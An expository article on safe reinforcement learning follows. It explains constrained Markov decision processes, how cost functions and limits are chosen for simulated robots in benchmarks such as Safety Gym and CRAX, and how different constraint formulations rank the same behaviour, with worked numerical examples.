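# Safety costs and constraint handling in reinforcement learning, and how well designs carry over to new tasks

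## How reinforcement learning states a safety requirement

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high numbers. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some ways of getting a high number are unacceptable. For example, a factory arm that hits the people next to it has failed, even if it assembles parts quickly.

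The example throughout is a small wheeled robot in a room. Its goal is a spot on the floor, and when the robot reaches it, a new goal appears somewhere else. Several circular patches of floor are hazard zones, which the robot can drive through but shouldn't.

The program that controls the robot is the *agent*. At each time step $t$, the agent receives the *state* $s_t$ (roughly, the robot's speed and heading and its distances to the goal and the hazards) and picks an *action* $a_t$, here how hard to drive each wheel. The robot moves, the next state is $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives a *reward* $r(s_t, a_t)$, such as one point for each goal. The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy. An *episode* is one run of fixed length, for instance 1,000 steps, from a starting layout.

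The rewards of an episode add up to its *return*. Many algorithms *discount* later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that with $\gamma = 0.99$ a goal reached 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a goal reached at once. Since chance enters both the policy and the room, the quantity to maximise is the *expected return*, the average over all the episodes that a policy might produce:

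$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2) + \dots + \gamma^T\,r(s_T,a_T)\big]$$

This formula doesn't include the hazard zones, so an agent that maximises it will drive through them whenever that is quicker. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) plotted single episodes of almost exactly this task in *CRAX*, a set of simulated tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning. An agent trained on reward alone drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while one trained with a limit on hazard contact drove around most of the hazards and reached 31.

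### The constrained Markov decision process

The model described so far, with its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, is a *Markov decision process*. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) The standard way to add a safety requirement is the *constrained* Markov decision process, or CMDP, for which papers in the field usually cite a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It has two further ingredients, a cost function $c$ and a cost limit $d$, and the problem becomes

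$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d.$$

Here $c(s_t, a_t)$ is the cost at step $t$. In the simplest case it is an indicator cost, equal to 1 if the robot is in a hazard zone and 0 if it isn't. The factor $\gamma_c$ discounts later costs and can differ from the reward discount $\gamma$. $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of an episode under the policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the most the designer will accept. Policies that meet the limit are *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. A problem can also have several costs, such as one for hazard zones and one for collisions with walls, each with its own limit, and a feasible policy must meet every limit.

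With an undiscounted indicator cost, episodes of 1,000 steps, and $d = 25$, the robot may spend an average of 25 steps per episode in hazard zones, or 2.5% of its time. A policy gains nothing under this formula by staying further below the limit. Because the limit applies to the average, a robot that avoids the hazards for nine episodes and sits in one for 250 steps during the tenth meets it exactly.

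Designers who can't accept that can choose another form of limit, such as a bound on the probability of any violation. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven common forms and describes expected total cost as one of the most popular. It is popular partly because $J_c$ has the same mathematical structure as $J_r$, so the methods that estimate an expected return can also estimate an expected cost.

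### Why the cost stands apart from the reward

A designer could instead subtract the harm from the reward, training the agent on $r - wc$ with a weight $w$ fixed in advance. Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI argued against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for *safe exploration*, meaning trial and error that avoids unacceptable errors.

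Their main objection is that the designer has to choose the penalty weight $w$ before seeing any behaviour. The designer starts with a requirement, such as "no more than 25 steps in hazard zones", and no formula converts it into the right $w$ ahead of training. If $w$ is too low, the agent learns to accept the penalty and break the requirement, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing useful.

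The two episodes from *CRAX* show how this goes wrong. Suppose, to invent a number, that the robot spends 60 more steps in hazard zones on the direct route than on the careful one. With one point per goal and a penalty of $w$ per hazard step, the careful route scores higher only if $33 - 60w < 31$, that is, if $w$ exceeds $1/30$. If the designer guessed $1/50$, the robot would learn to take the direct route. The $1/30$ threshold depends on how many goals a shortcut saves and how long it takes to cross a hazard, and nobody knows either until an agent has learned to drive.

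OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the paper, makes the same case with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the trips pay well enough, collisions are worth it. Under a constraint the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. (That adjustable fine is what the literature calls a Lagrange multiplier.)

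Ray and colleagues also point out that a fixed penalty, even one that eventually produces a safe policy, does not account for what happens during training. They add that safety requirements are usually satisfied at some level of cost, and reducing the cost further makes nothing usefully safer. The limit $d$ marks that level. With a penalty, which has no such threshold, the robot keeps giving up goals to avoid hazard steps after it is safe enough.

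Some experimental evidence supports the worry about fixed penalties. Tomilin and colleagues compared a method that subtracts cost from reward with one that adjusts a multiplier, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, each method kept average cost under the limit on seven of the eight tasks. At the hardest level, the fixed penalty did so on two tasks and the multiplier on all eight. But the multiplier method's caution limited its reward, and it was the safe method with the highest reward in only two of the 24 combinations of task and level.

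Some researchers also prefer constraints for goals other than safety. In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) argued that many aspects of desired behaviour, such as variety and closeness to an expert's demonstrations, are easier to express as constraints than as reward. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further and defines robot tasks using constraints alone, which removes the need to design a reward.

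Ray and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it produces an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward does. Constraints may therefore only move the problem from the reward to the cost. They answer that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They also conjecture that a cost will carry over between tasks better than a reward, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building, but they leave experiments on this to future work.

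The limit on cost is also a human choice. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) warns that a loose cost function may fail to keep the agent safe while it learns, and that a bound of zero or less can ruin its reward. Researchers often reuse a familiar number. Ray and colleagues set $d = 25$ in their experiments, and Tomilin and colleagues also used 25, for tasks where a unit of cost can mean touching an obstacle, exceeding a speed limit or putting the wrong foot on the floor. The same limit is probably not right for all of these.

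Separating the cost from the reward lets the designer state an outcome that anyone can check after training, instead of a penalty weight whose effects nobody can foresee. This seems useful, provided the cost measures the right thing, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Ray and colleagues published their argument together with Safety Gym, a test suite that much later work uses. It simulates three robots: Point, which turns and moves on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels and is the robot in the example here; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot can attempt three tasks. In Goal it moves to a series of positions, in Button it presses a series of highlighted buttons, and in Push it pushes a box to a target.

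In Safety Gym, agents must avoid hazard zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and the wrong buttons. Each combination of robot and task has three versions, with no hazards, some hazards or many, which makes 27 environments, 18 of them with constraints. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of each episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. In the standard set-up, the reward includes small bonuses for progress, and the cost is a single indicator that equals 1 for any unsafe interaction. The user sets the limit on cost.

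Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym as *Safety-Gymnasium* after one of its software components lost support. They added two robots (a racing car and a four-legged "ant"), tasks with several agents, tasks with camera input, and a pair of robot hands whose finger joints must stay within a set range. In Velocity, another new task, a robot gets more reward for moving faster but must stay within a speed limit. Circle, which was only a debugging task in Safety Gym, became a regular one. A companion library contains 16 algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues describe Safety-Gymnasium as the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning in continuous control, and several of the *CRAX* tasks are derived from it. All of these tasks are simulated, and Ji and colleagues caution that results may not carry over to complex real-world applications. They also note that they did not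 fully cover constraints specific to working alongside humans.

### Measurement and inclusion

A designer who uses a CMDP makes two separate decisions. *Constraint measurement* is the choice of what the cost measures and on what scale. *Constraint inclusion* is the choice of how to apply the limit during learning, for example by adding a penalty, using a multiplier, blocking certain actions or ending the episode early. Wachi and colleagues similarly separate formulating the problem from optimising the policy, though their formulation step also includes the form of the limit.

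A cost measure can leave out things that matter for safety. In the easier constrained version of Safety Gym's Goal task, hitting the vase in the room adds no cost, so a robot could hit it in every episode and still have a perfect safety record. A cost measure can also fail to distinguish small violations from large ones. An indicator cost is 1 whether the robot clips the edge of a hazard or is in the middle of it, whereas one *CRAX* task uses a cost that grows with the depth of intrusion.

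Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that a limit on expected total cost treats rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones. They propose tracking the longest unbroken run of costly steps instead. With an indicator cost, 25 isolated costly steps and one unbroken run of 25 both total 25, but the longest run is 1 in the first case and 25 in the second.

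Inclusion can fail even when nobody disputes the measurement. Ji and colleagues ran nine algorithms on the Car robot in the easier constrained Goal task, all with a cost limit of 25. The table shows five of them, with their cost ratios converted into average cost per episode. PPO and TRPO are general-purpose learning algorithms, and PPO does not take cost into account here.

| Method | How the limit enters learning | Reward, as a share of PPO's | Average cost (limit 25) |
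|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | It doesn't | 100% | about 60 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjustable multiplier on the cost | 43% | about 10 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | The same, on a different base algorithm | 82% | about 27 |
| CPO | A small constrained problem solved at each update | 78% | about 41 |
| CPPO-PID | Multiplier steered by a feedback controller | 3% | about 62 |

Results varied widely between methods given the same robot, cost and limit. One method stayed far below the limit, another slightly exceeded it, and CPPO-PID earned almost no reward while exceeding the limit by more than the agent that ignored cost. This variation matters more than the ranking, which changes from task to task. CPPO-PID does much better on several other tasks.

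Ending an episode at any violation cuts off all future reward. According to *CaT* (2024), a paper on legged robots, this can be too conservative and can leave the agent with nothing to learn from, because it never gets to practise recovering from a violation. The paper instead cuts off future reward with a probability that rises with the size of the violation. This still lets the agent trade harm against task success. According to *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), the best policy will then generally keep some violations, wherever the extra reward exceeds the expected loss.

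The two decisions also affect each other. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on a spacecraft that captures tumbling debris, applies the same technique to many constraints at once and uses the worst violation to set the probability. Unless the designer first rescales the violations, the constraint whose units give the largest numbers dominates. If a designer measured a robot's intrusion into hazards in millimetres and its excess speed in metres per second, the robot would learn mostly about hazards, only because of the choice of units.

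### Safety during training and safety of the finished policy

The condition $J_c(\pi) \le d$ applies to a single policy, but training produces a long succession of them. OpenAI gives the example of a factory arm that begins by flailing at random because it has not yet learned anything. Even if the final policy never touches a person, earlier ones may have endangered people during training. The safety of these earlier policies matters when training on a real machine, but not in a simulator, where only the final policy counts.

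Ray and colleagues report two safety figures. One is the average cost per episode, which at the end of training describes the finished policy. The other is the *cost rate*, the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode met the limit. Their runs with the Car robot lasted 10 million steps, so a run at exactly that rate would contain 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet the limit on average.

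They concede that the cost rate can mislead. A run that swings between very safe and very unsafe can score the same as a steady one, and a bad start affects the score less in a long run. Ji and colleagues found such swings in PPO-Lagrangian, which was far above the limit and far below it more often during training than CPO was. Eckel and colleagues designed their measure of consecutive steps that incur a cost with training in mind.

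One common family of algorithms learns only from fresh experience, with no store of past events and no model of the surroundings. Ray and colleagues observe that these algorithms have to keep running into hazards to learn about them, so they thought methods with a memory or a model especially promising. Much of the evidence on safe reinforcement learning nonetheless concerns the finished policy. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, call a policy safe if its cost averaged below 25 over 128 test episodes after 500 million steps of training. They report violations during training separately.

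## Measuring a violation at a single time step

A robot can break a rule briefly or for a long time, and by a little or a lot. A cost function reduces this to one number per time step, which designers can choose in several ways.

Most costs for physical hazards start from the distance between the robot and the nearest hazard, which this section calls the *clearance*. If a circular hazard zone has radius $R$ and the robot is at distance $\rho_t$ from its centre at step $t$, the clearance is

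$$z_t = \rho_t - R.$$

Clearance is positive outside the zone, zero on the edge and negative inside. (Papers often write $d$ for this distance, but here $d$ is the cost limit.)

Suppose robot A starts 0.9 m from the edge of a zone, and its clearance over the next five steps is 0.6, 0.2, −0.1, −0.3 and 0.4 m. It approaches the zone, spends two steps inside, where its clearance is negative, and leaves. Real robots move much less in one step, but large jumps keep the arithmetic short.

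### Costs that begin at the violation

The indicator cost is 1 when the clearance $z_t \le 0$ and 0 otherwise. It needs very little input, and for a solid obstacle a bumper switch is enough. Before the violation, the learner receives 0 at every step, whether the robot is across the room or about to drive in. During the violation, it receives 1 at every step, however deep the robot is, so steps towards the edge and towards the centre have the same cost. The cost returns to 0 as soon as the robot is out. Robot A's total cost is 2.

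The *depth of intrusion* is

$$c_t = \max(0, -z_t) = \max(0, R - \rho_t).$$

*Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) uses this cost for hazards with radii of 0.15 and 0.30. The designer now needs to know the hazard's location and shape. The cost is still 0 everywhere outside the hazard, so the learner gets no warning before entering. Inside, the cost rises as the robot goes deeper and falls as it heads out. Robot A's total is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

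Depth is a useful measure only for hazards that a robot can enter. A robot that drives into a pillar stops at its surface, so a designer who wants to distinguish a tap from a crash has to measure something else, such as the speed or force of the impact.

Some designers compute a signed distance but use only its sign in the cost. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) defines the cost of a step as 1 if a continuous margin function $\nu$ is zero or negative in the next state, and 0 otherwise. The inputs to $\nu$ are features of the robot and its surroundings, such as the positions of the robot and of obstacles. As with any other indicator cost, the learner receives 1 during a violation and 0 before and after it.

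The margin is also useful outside the cost. If the clearance $\nu$ is greater than $\Delta$, the farthest the robot can move in one step, then no action can produce a violation at the next step. Kwon and colleagues use a similar check, with a threshold of 0.275, to decide when to examine the robot's actions more closely. Their stated assumption bounds only changes in the robot's own features, so a moving obstacle would need a separate allowance. The check also becomes less useful as the steps get larger. Robot A covers 0.7 m in one step on the way out, so the check would rule out a violation only when its clearance is above 0.7 m.

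### Costs that begin earlier

A *hinge cost* with a safety margin $m$ starts before the robot reaches the hazard:

$$c_t = \max(0, m - z_t).$$

A margin-based cost needs the same inputs as depth, plus a choice of the margin $m$. With a margin of 0.3 m, robot A's cost is zero when it is 0.6 m from the zone and 0.1 when it is 0.2 m away, even though it is still outside. Inside the zone, the cost is 0.4 and then 0.6. After a robot leaves the zone, the cost keeps falling until it reaches zero at 0.3 m away, but A's last step takes it straight to 0.4 m, where the cost is already zero. The total is 1.1.

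*Adaptive Aggregation for Safety-Critical Control* (2023) uses a rescaled version, $\max(0, 1 - \text{dist}/\alpha)$, where $\text{dist}$ is the distance to the unsafe region and $\alpha$ is the margin. Because $\text{dist}$ is never negative, the cost rises from 0 to 1 as the robot approaches the region and stays at 1 throughout the violation. The learner therefore gets a graded warning but no measure of how deep the violation is. When $\alpha = 0$, the paper uses a plain indicator. The stated reason for preferring the graded version is that a continuous cost suffers less from approximation errors. If the learner misjudges its position by a centimetre near the edge, an indicator can be wrong by a full unit, while a hinge changes only slightly.

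The same formula works for hazards that aren't areas of floor. One of the paper's tasks uses a simulated running robot whose height must stay between 0.4 and 1, so the distance to the unsafe region is the smaller of the gaps to those two bounds. *SAMBA* (2020) measures its margin as an angle. A pendulum must avoid the band between 20° and 30°, but the cost begins 45° outside the band on either side and rises linearly to a peak at 25°. The cost is already half its maximum at 0°, 20° short of the band, and reaches 90% at the band's edge. The learner therefore gets plenty of warning, but the cost barely changes when the violation starts.

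A designer can also add a margin to an indicator by moving the threshold outwards. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model wrote one cost function that reads the robot's simulated distance sensors and returns 1 if they detect a hazard within about 0.60 m or a pillar within about 0.75 m. The researchers wanted a cautious function that would label 10% to 30% of safe samples as unsafe. An earlier version labelled 2% of them unsafe and this one labelled 40%, so even a margin in metres can be hard to set by judgement.

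With a margin, the hinge total alone also can't show whether a robot entered the zone. Robot A's hinge total of 1.1 is the same as that of a robot that spends eleven steps at 0.2 m and never enters the zone. Anyone training with a hinge therefore has to count violations separately to know whether the robot broke the rule.

The *approach cost* charges for movement towards the hazard, wherever it happens:

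$$c_t = \max(z_{t-1} - z_t,\ 0).$$

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tried this cost as a denser alternative to the indicator and called it very conservative, because any step that brings the agent closer to a hazard incurs a cost. The calculation uses the clearance at two successive steps, so a designer who wants the cost to depend only on the current state has to include the previous clearance in that state. Robot A incurs costs of 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on its way in and none on its way out, for a total of 1.2.

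With signed clearance, this cost totals 0.8 for a robot that drives from 0.9 m to 0.1 m from the zone and turns back without ever entering it. The cost is zero while a robot is parked inside the zone. The learner therefore gets a strong signal before the violation, a signal during the violation only while the robot goes deeper, and none afterwards unless the robot turns back towards the hazard.

### Barrier functions and safety indices

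Control engineers have their own measures of safety. He and colleagues list potential functions, safety indices and control barrier functions among them. A safety index usually combines distance and closing speed into one number. For a barrier function, Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition: a smooth function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive exactly when the system is safe. To keep it that way, the controller must satisfy

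$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = kh$. If $h$ is the clearance and $k$ is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.9 m/s when it is 0.9 m away and 0.2 m/s when it is 0.2 m away, and at the edge it may not approach at all. Guerrier and colleagues note that one could instead require $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere, but then the robot could never move closer to any hazard, which would get in the way of its task.

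This measure requires more information than the others. Basic versions need a model of the robot and its surroundings to predict how an action will change $h$. Clearance alone may also be a poor choice of $h$, because a robot with momentum may be unable to brake as quickly as the condition requires. In that case, $h$ has to include speed as well as distance.

Guerrier and colleagues describe the condition mainly as a restriction on actions. A designer can turn it into a graded cost by charging for the shortfall. In discrete steps, with clearance as $h$ and a number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, one such cost is

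$$c_t = \max(0,\ (1-\kappa)\,z_{t-1} - z_t).$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, a robot outside the unsafe region incurs a safety cost only if it uses up more than half of its remaining clearance in one step. Inside the region, it incurs a cost at every step that doesn't at least halve its depth, so a robot parked at a depth of 0.3 m incurs 0.15 per step. After it leaves, the clearance rule applies again.

At $\kappa = 0$ this formula becomes the approach cost, and at $\kappa = 1$ it becomes the depth cost. Values in between avoid the main defect of each. The approach cost penalizes the robot even for approaching a hazard slowly, and the depth cost gives the learner no warning before the robot enters one.

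### Two robots in opposite order

Suppose robot B also starts at 0.9 m and has clearances of 0.6, 0.2, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.6 m. It goes deeper into the zone than A but is inside for only one step. The table gives robot A's cost at each step and the totals for both robots.

| Robot A's clearance (m) | Indicator | Depth | Hinge, 0.3 m margin | Approach | Barrier shortfall, $\kappa = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
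| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| −0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for A** | **2** | **0.4** | **1.1** | **1.2** | **0.55** |
| **Total for B** | **1** | **0.5** | **1.0** | **1.4** | **0.7** |

A is twice as bad as B when measured by the indicator, but B is worse when measured by depth. A limit of 1.5 on the indicator total would rule out A and allow B, while a limit of 0.45 on the depth total would rule out B and allow A.

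Which order is right depends on how the harm comes about. If the zone is a patch of floor under a leaking pipe, the damage probably depends on how long the robot stays there, and the indicator is the better measure. If the zone is a pond that gets deeper towards the middle, one step at 0.5 m may be worse than two near the edge. The designer has to know, or guess, which kind of harm applies, because it can't be derived from the mathematics of the constrained problem.

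The ranking of A and B can depend even on the margin. With a hinge cost, B is worse for any margin below 0.1 m and A is worse for any margin above it. A designer who widened the margin to give the learner more warning could accidentally reverse the ranking.

### The five cost types in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues sort the costs in the CRAX test suite into five types: hazard, velocity, height, contact and boundary. The table leaves out the weights that multiply each term.

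| Type | What adds cost | Binary or graded |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Touching a solid obstacle | Binary |
| Hazard | Entering a cylindrical zone | Graded: $\max(0, 1 - \rho/R)$ |
| Hazard | Entering a cube-shaped zone | Binary |
| Velocity | Exceeding a speed limit $\tau$ | Binary by default, with an optional hinge $\max(0, v - \tau)$ |
| Height | Rising above a ceiling $h_{\max}$ | Graded: $\max(0, h - h_{\max})/\delta$, where $\delta$ sets the scale |
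| Contact | Putting a restricted foot on the floor | Binary for each foot |
| Boundary | Leaving the permitted area | Binary |

The hardest level of the Goal task contains both cylinders and cubes. With equal weights, a robot halfway between the edge and the centre of a cylinder incurs a cost of 0.5, while one that clips the corner of a cube incurs a cost of 1. The suite therefore measures violations differently depending on the hazard's shape, although nothing suggests that cubes are more harmful.

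In the Pathway task, where a two-legged robot has to step around hazard zones, the cost is the square of a foot's relative depth in a zone. A foot 10% of the way to the centre has a cost of 0.01, while a foot at the centre has a cost of 1. Squaring therefore makes the cost of shallow violations very small. With a weight of 1, the suite's limit of 25 would allow 2,500 violations at 10% depth.

"Binary" can also be slightly misleading, because some tasks add up several indicators at each step. In the Lift task, a six-legged robot has to keep certain feet off the ground, and the suite adds up one indicator per restricted foot. The hardest level restricts four feet, so the cost of a single step can reach four times the weight. The Reach task adds one indicator for each hazard that a robot arm overlaps. The simulator detects these overlaps by checking a set of points along the arm.

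The thresholds are in physical units, but not all of them are based on harm. Tomilin and colleagues set the speed limits relative to the speed an unconstrained agent reaches. For the humanoid robot, this gives limits of 1.41, 1.06 and 0.71 m/s at the three levels of difficulty. This is a sensible way to make a test harder, but a designer who wanted to prevent injuries would have to base the limit on how fast the robot can go before a collision hurts someone.

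### Sparse and dense costs

A cost is *sparse* if it is zero until something goes wrong, and *dense* if it also varies in states where nothing has gone wrong yet. This distinction is separate from the one between binary and graded costs. The depth cost is graded but sparse, because it is zero until the robot is inside. The hinge and approach costs are dense.

Sparsity matters because the learner has to work out which earlier actions led to the violation. Most algorithms do this by learning to predict future cost from the current state. After enough episodes, the prediction can be high at 0.2 m even though the cost there is zero, so the learner can get some warning even with an indicator. But to learn that prediction, it has to enter the hazard enough times to connect the entry with the steps before it. He and colleagues compare this to the difficulty of learning from rare rewards.

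Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) show an extreme case in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*. Their learner trains only on recordings of simulated highway driving. Each unsafe recording stops at the first violation, when the car comes within 0.2 units of another vehicle, and only that step has a cost label. A cost predictor trained on these labels gave values near zero almost everywhere except at the final unsafe position, even in states where the car was already dangerously close. When the researchers spread each label over the steps that led up to it, the predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic. This comparison covers only one simulated road.

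Training with a limit of zero also provides some indirect evidence. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, compared eleven methods on the hardest versions of several Safety Gymnasium tasks. In the Goal task with the Point robot, the safest method avoided violations in 88% of episodes, but its average reward was negative. They suggest that sparse costs and noise in the training updates partly explain this result. This seems plausible, but the comparison varied the method and not the cost, so it can't separate the effect of sparse costs from that of noise.

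Making a cost denser can change the problem being solved. Gelo and colleagues prove that moving cost between steps doesn't change which policies meet the limit or which policy is best, as long as every episode's total stays the same. A hinge can increase the total because it adds cost for near misses, so a policy that met the limit before may no longer meet it. The proof also assumes undiscounted costs. With discounting, moving a cost to an earlier step increases the total.

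He and colleagues use separate names for the two purposes of a cost. The *extrinsic* cost defines what counts as a violation, and the *intrinsic* cost is an extra term that helps the learner avoid one. A designer can then experiment with the intrinsic cost without losing track of what counts as a violation.

### Units and scale

An indicator total is a number of steps, so it doesn't depend on whether the designer measures distance in metres or centimetres, but a graded cost usually does. If a designer changes a speed hinge from metres per second to kilometres per hour, every cost becomes 3.6 times larger, and an unchanged limit becomes 3.6 times stricter.

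The unscaled depth cost also depends on the size of the hazard. A robot at the centre of a hazard incurs a cost of 0.30 per step if the radius is 0.30 and 0.15 if the radius is 0.15. A limit of 25 would let it stay there for 83 steps in the first case and 166 in the second, compared with 25 under an indicator cost. CRAX divides by the radius, so the cost at the centre of any cylinder is 1 before weighting. But 5 cm of intrusion then has a higher cost in a small zone than in a large one, which may or may not match the harm.

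The time represented by a count of steps depends on the length of each step. In CRAX, the simulated ant acts every 0.05 seconds and the two-legged walker every 0.008 seconds. If the weight is 1, the same limit of 25 on speeding allows the ant 1.25 seconds over the speed limit and the walker 0.2 seconds. Wagner and colleagues note that the scale of the cost in Safety Gymnasium also varies from task to task.

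### One cost or several

Most robots have more than one way to cause harm. A designer can combine the costs into a weighted sum with a single limit,

$$J_{c}(\pi) \le d, \qquad c_t = \sum_i w_i\, c_{i,t},$$

or give each cost its own limit, $J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i$ for every $i$.

CRAX does the former. Its Pathway task, for example, adds a cost for falling over to the cost for stepping in hazards. If a fall had a weight of 10 and hazards a weight of 1, one fall would count as much as ten time steps with a foot in the centre of a hazard zone. The designer has to choose this ratio before training, much like the penalty weight $w$ earlier, but here the choice compares one harm with another instead of comparing harm with task success. The agent can still trade one violation for the other, and it will tend to commit whichever earns the most reward per unit of cost.

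Units matter here too, as in the earlier example of millimetres and metres per second. A designer can rescale the terms first, for instance by dividing each violation by the largest value seen so far.

Some designs combine costs without adding them. Safety Gym's single indicator gives a cost of 1 when a robot touches a pillar while standing in a hazard zone, whereas a sum of indicators with equal weights of 1 would give 2. The depth cost in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* uses only the closest hazard, so when a robot is in the overlap of two zones, only one of them counts. CRAX's Goal task sums over all hazards and would count both.

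Separate limits prevent the agent from trading one harm for another. Suppose a designer allows 20 steps in hazard zones and 5 wall contacts per episode. Any policy that meets both limits keeps the unweighted sum at or below 25, but a policy with no hazard steps and 25 wall contacts also meets that limit on the sum while breaking the wall-contact limit. Separate limits are therefore at least as strict as a single limit of 25 on the sum, so the best reward under them is equal or lower.

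Using several costs also complicates training, because the learner has to estimate each one separately and the limits may conflict. Gelo and colleagues, whose method handles a single yes/no constraint, expect extending it to several constraints to be straightforward, but they say that balancing them is an open question.

In some rooms no policy will meet every limit. Suppose the robot can either follow the wall, with 15 contacts and no hazard steps, or cross the middle, with 30 hazard steps and no contacts. Each route breaks one of the two separate limits, so the designer learns that the limits cannot both be met. A single limit of 25 on the sum would accept the route along the wall, even though it makes three times as many contacts as the designer allowed.

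## From single-step costs to a limit on behaviour

A cost function gives one number per time step. To turn those numbers into a requirement, the designer has to decide how to combine them within an episode and how to treat differences between episodes, since the same policy can have no cost in one episode and a high cost in the next.

Two invented policies for the wheeled robot show how much this matters. Both run in episodes of 1,000 steps, numbered from 0, with an indicator cost. Policy P enters the edge of a hazard zone at step 100 of every episode and incurs no other cost, so each episode costs 1. Policy Q avoids the zone completely in 95% of episodes. In the other 5%, the robot gets stuck in the zone from step 100 to step 119, which costs 20. The expected total cost is 1 for P and 0.05 × 20 = 1 for Q.

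Wachi and colleagues define seven ways to state the limit. Some allow both P and Q or rule out both, while others allow only one.

### Limits on an average

The standard CMDP limits *expected cumulative cost*, $J_c(\pi)\le d$, which caps the average total cost over episodes. Without discounting, P and Q both satisfy a limit of 1. Chen and Paternain point out in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a policy can satisfy such a limit with violations in every episode, as P does.

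Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) note in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy in a CMDP may have to choose some actions at random. This can happen because the limit applies to an average. Suppose the robot comes to a fork once per episode. The direct route gives 33 goals and 50 unsafe steps, and the careful route gives 31 goals and no unsafe steps. With $d = 25$, the best policy takes the direct route half the time. It averages 32 goals and 25 unsafe steps, but half of its episodes have 50 unsafe steps, twice the limit.

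The limit on *expected visits to unsafe states* replaces the cost with a set of states $S_{\text{unsafe}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma_c^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}})\right]\le d$$

$\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This formulation is expected cumulative cost with an indicator as the cost, so the designer must specify which states are unsafe but not how bad each one is. Wachi and colleagues consider it well suited to robots in dangerous surroundings, such as a disaster site.

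The limit on *expected per-step cost* applies separately at each moment, with a threshold $d_t$ that can change over time:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t)]\le d_t \quad\text{for every } t$$

This constraint averages the cost at each time step across episodes. If the threshold is 0.1 at every step, Q passes because its average cost never exceeds 0.05, but P fails because its average cost at step 100 is 1. If P entered the zone at a random step instead, its average cost at any one step would be 0.001 and it would pass, even though the robot would do just as much damage. This form therefore makes most sense when the harm depends on timing, such as when people cross the room at a known time.

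### Limits on a probability

A *joint chance constraint* caps the probability that anything goes wrong during the episode:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\text{ for at least one } t\right]\le\delta$$

A cap of 10% on the share of episodes with a violation accepts Q, which has one in 5% of episodes, and rejects P, which has one in every episode. Under this limit, 20 steps in the hazard zone are no worse than one. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) observe in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that after an early violation the later actions are irrelevant, since the episode already counts as unsafe. So this limit gives a robot that has strayed into the zone no reason to leave.

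The remaining three formulations require the limit to hold *almost surely*, which is the mathematical term for "with probability 1". The limit on *almost-sure cumulative cost* is

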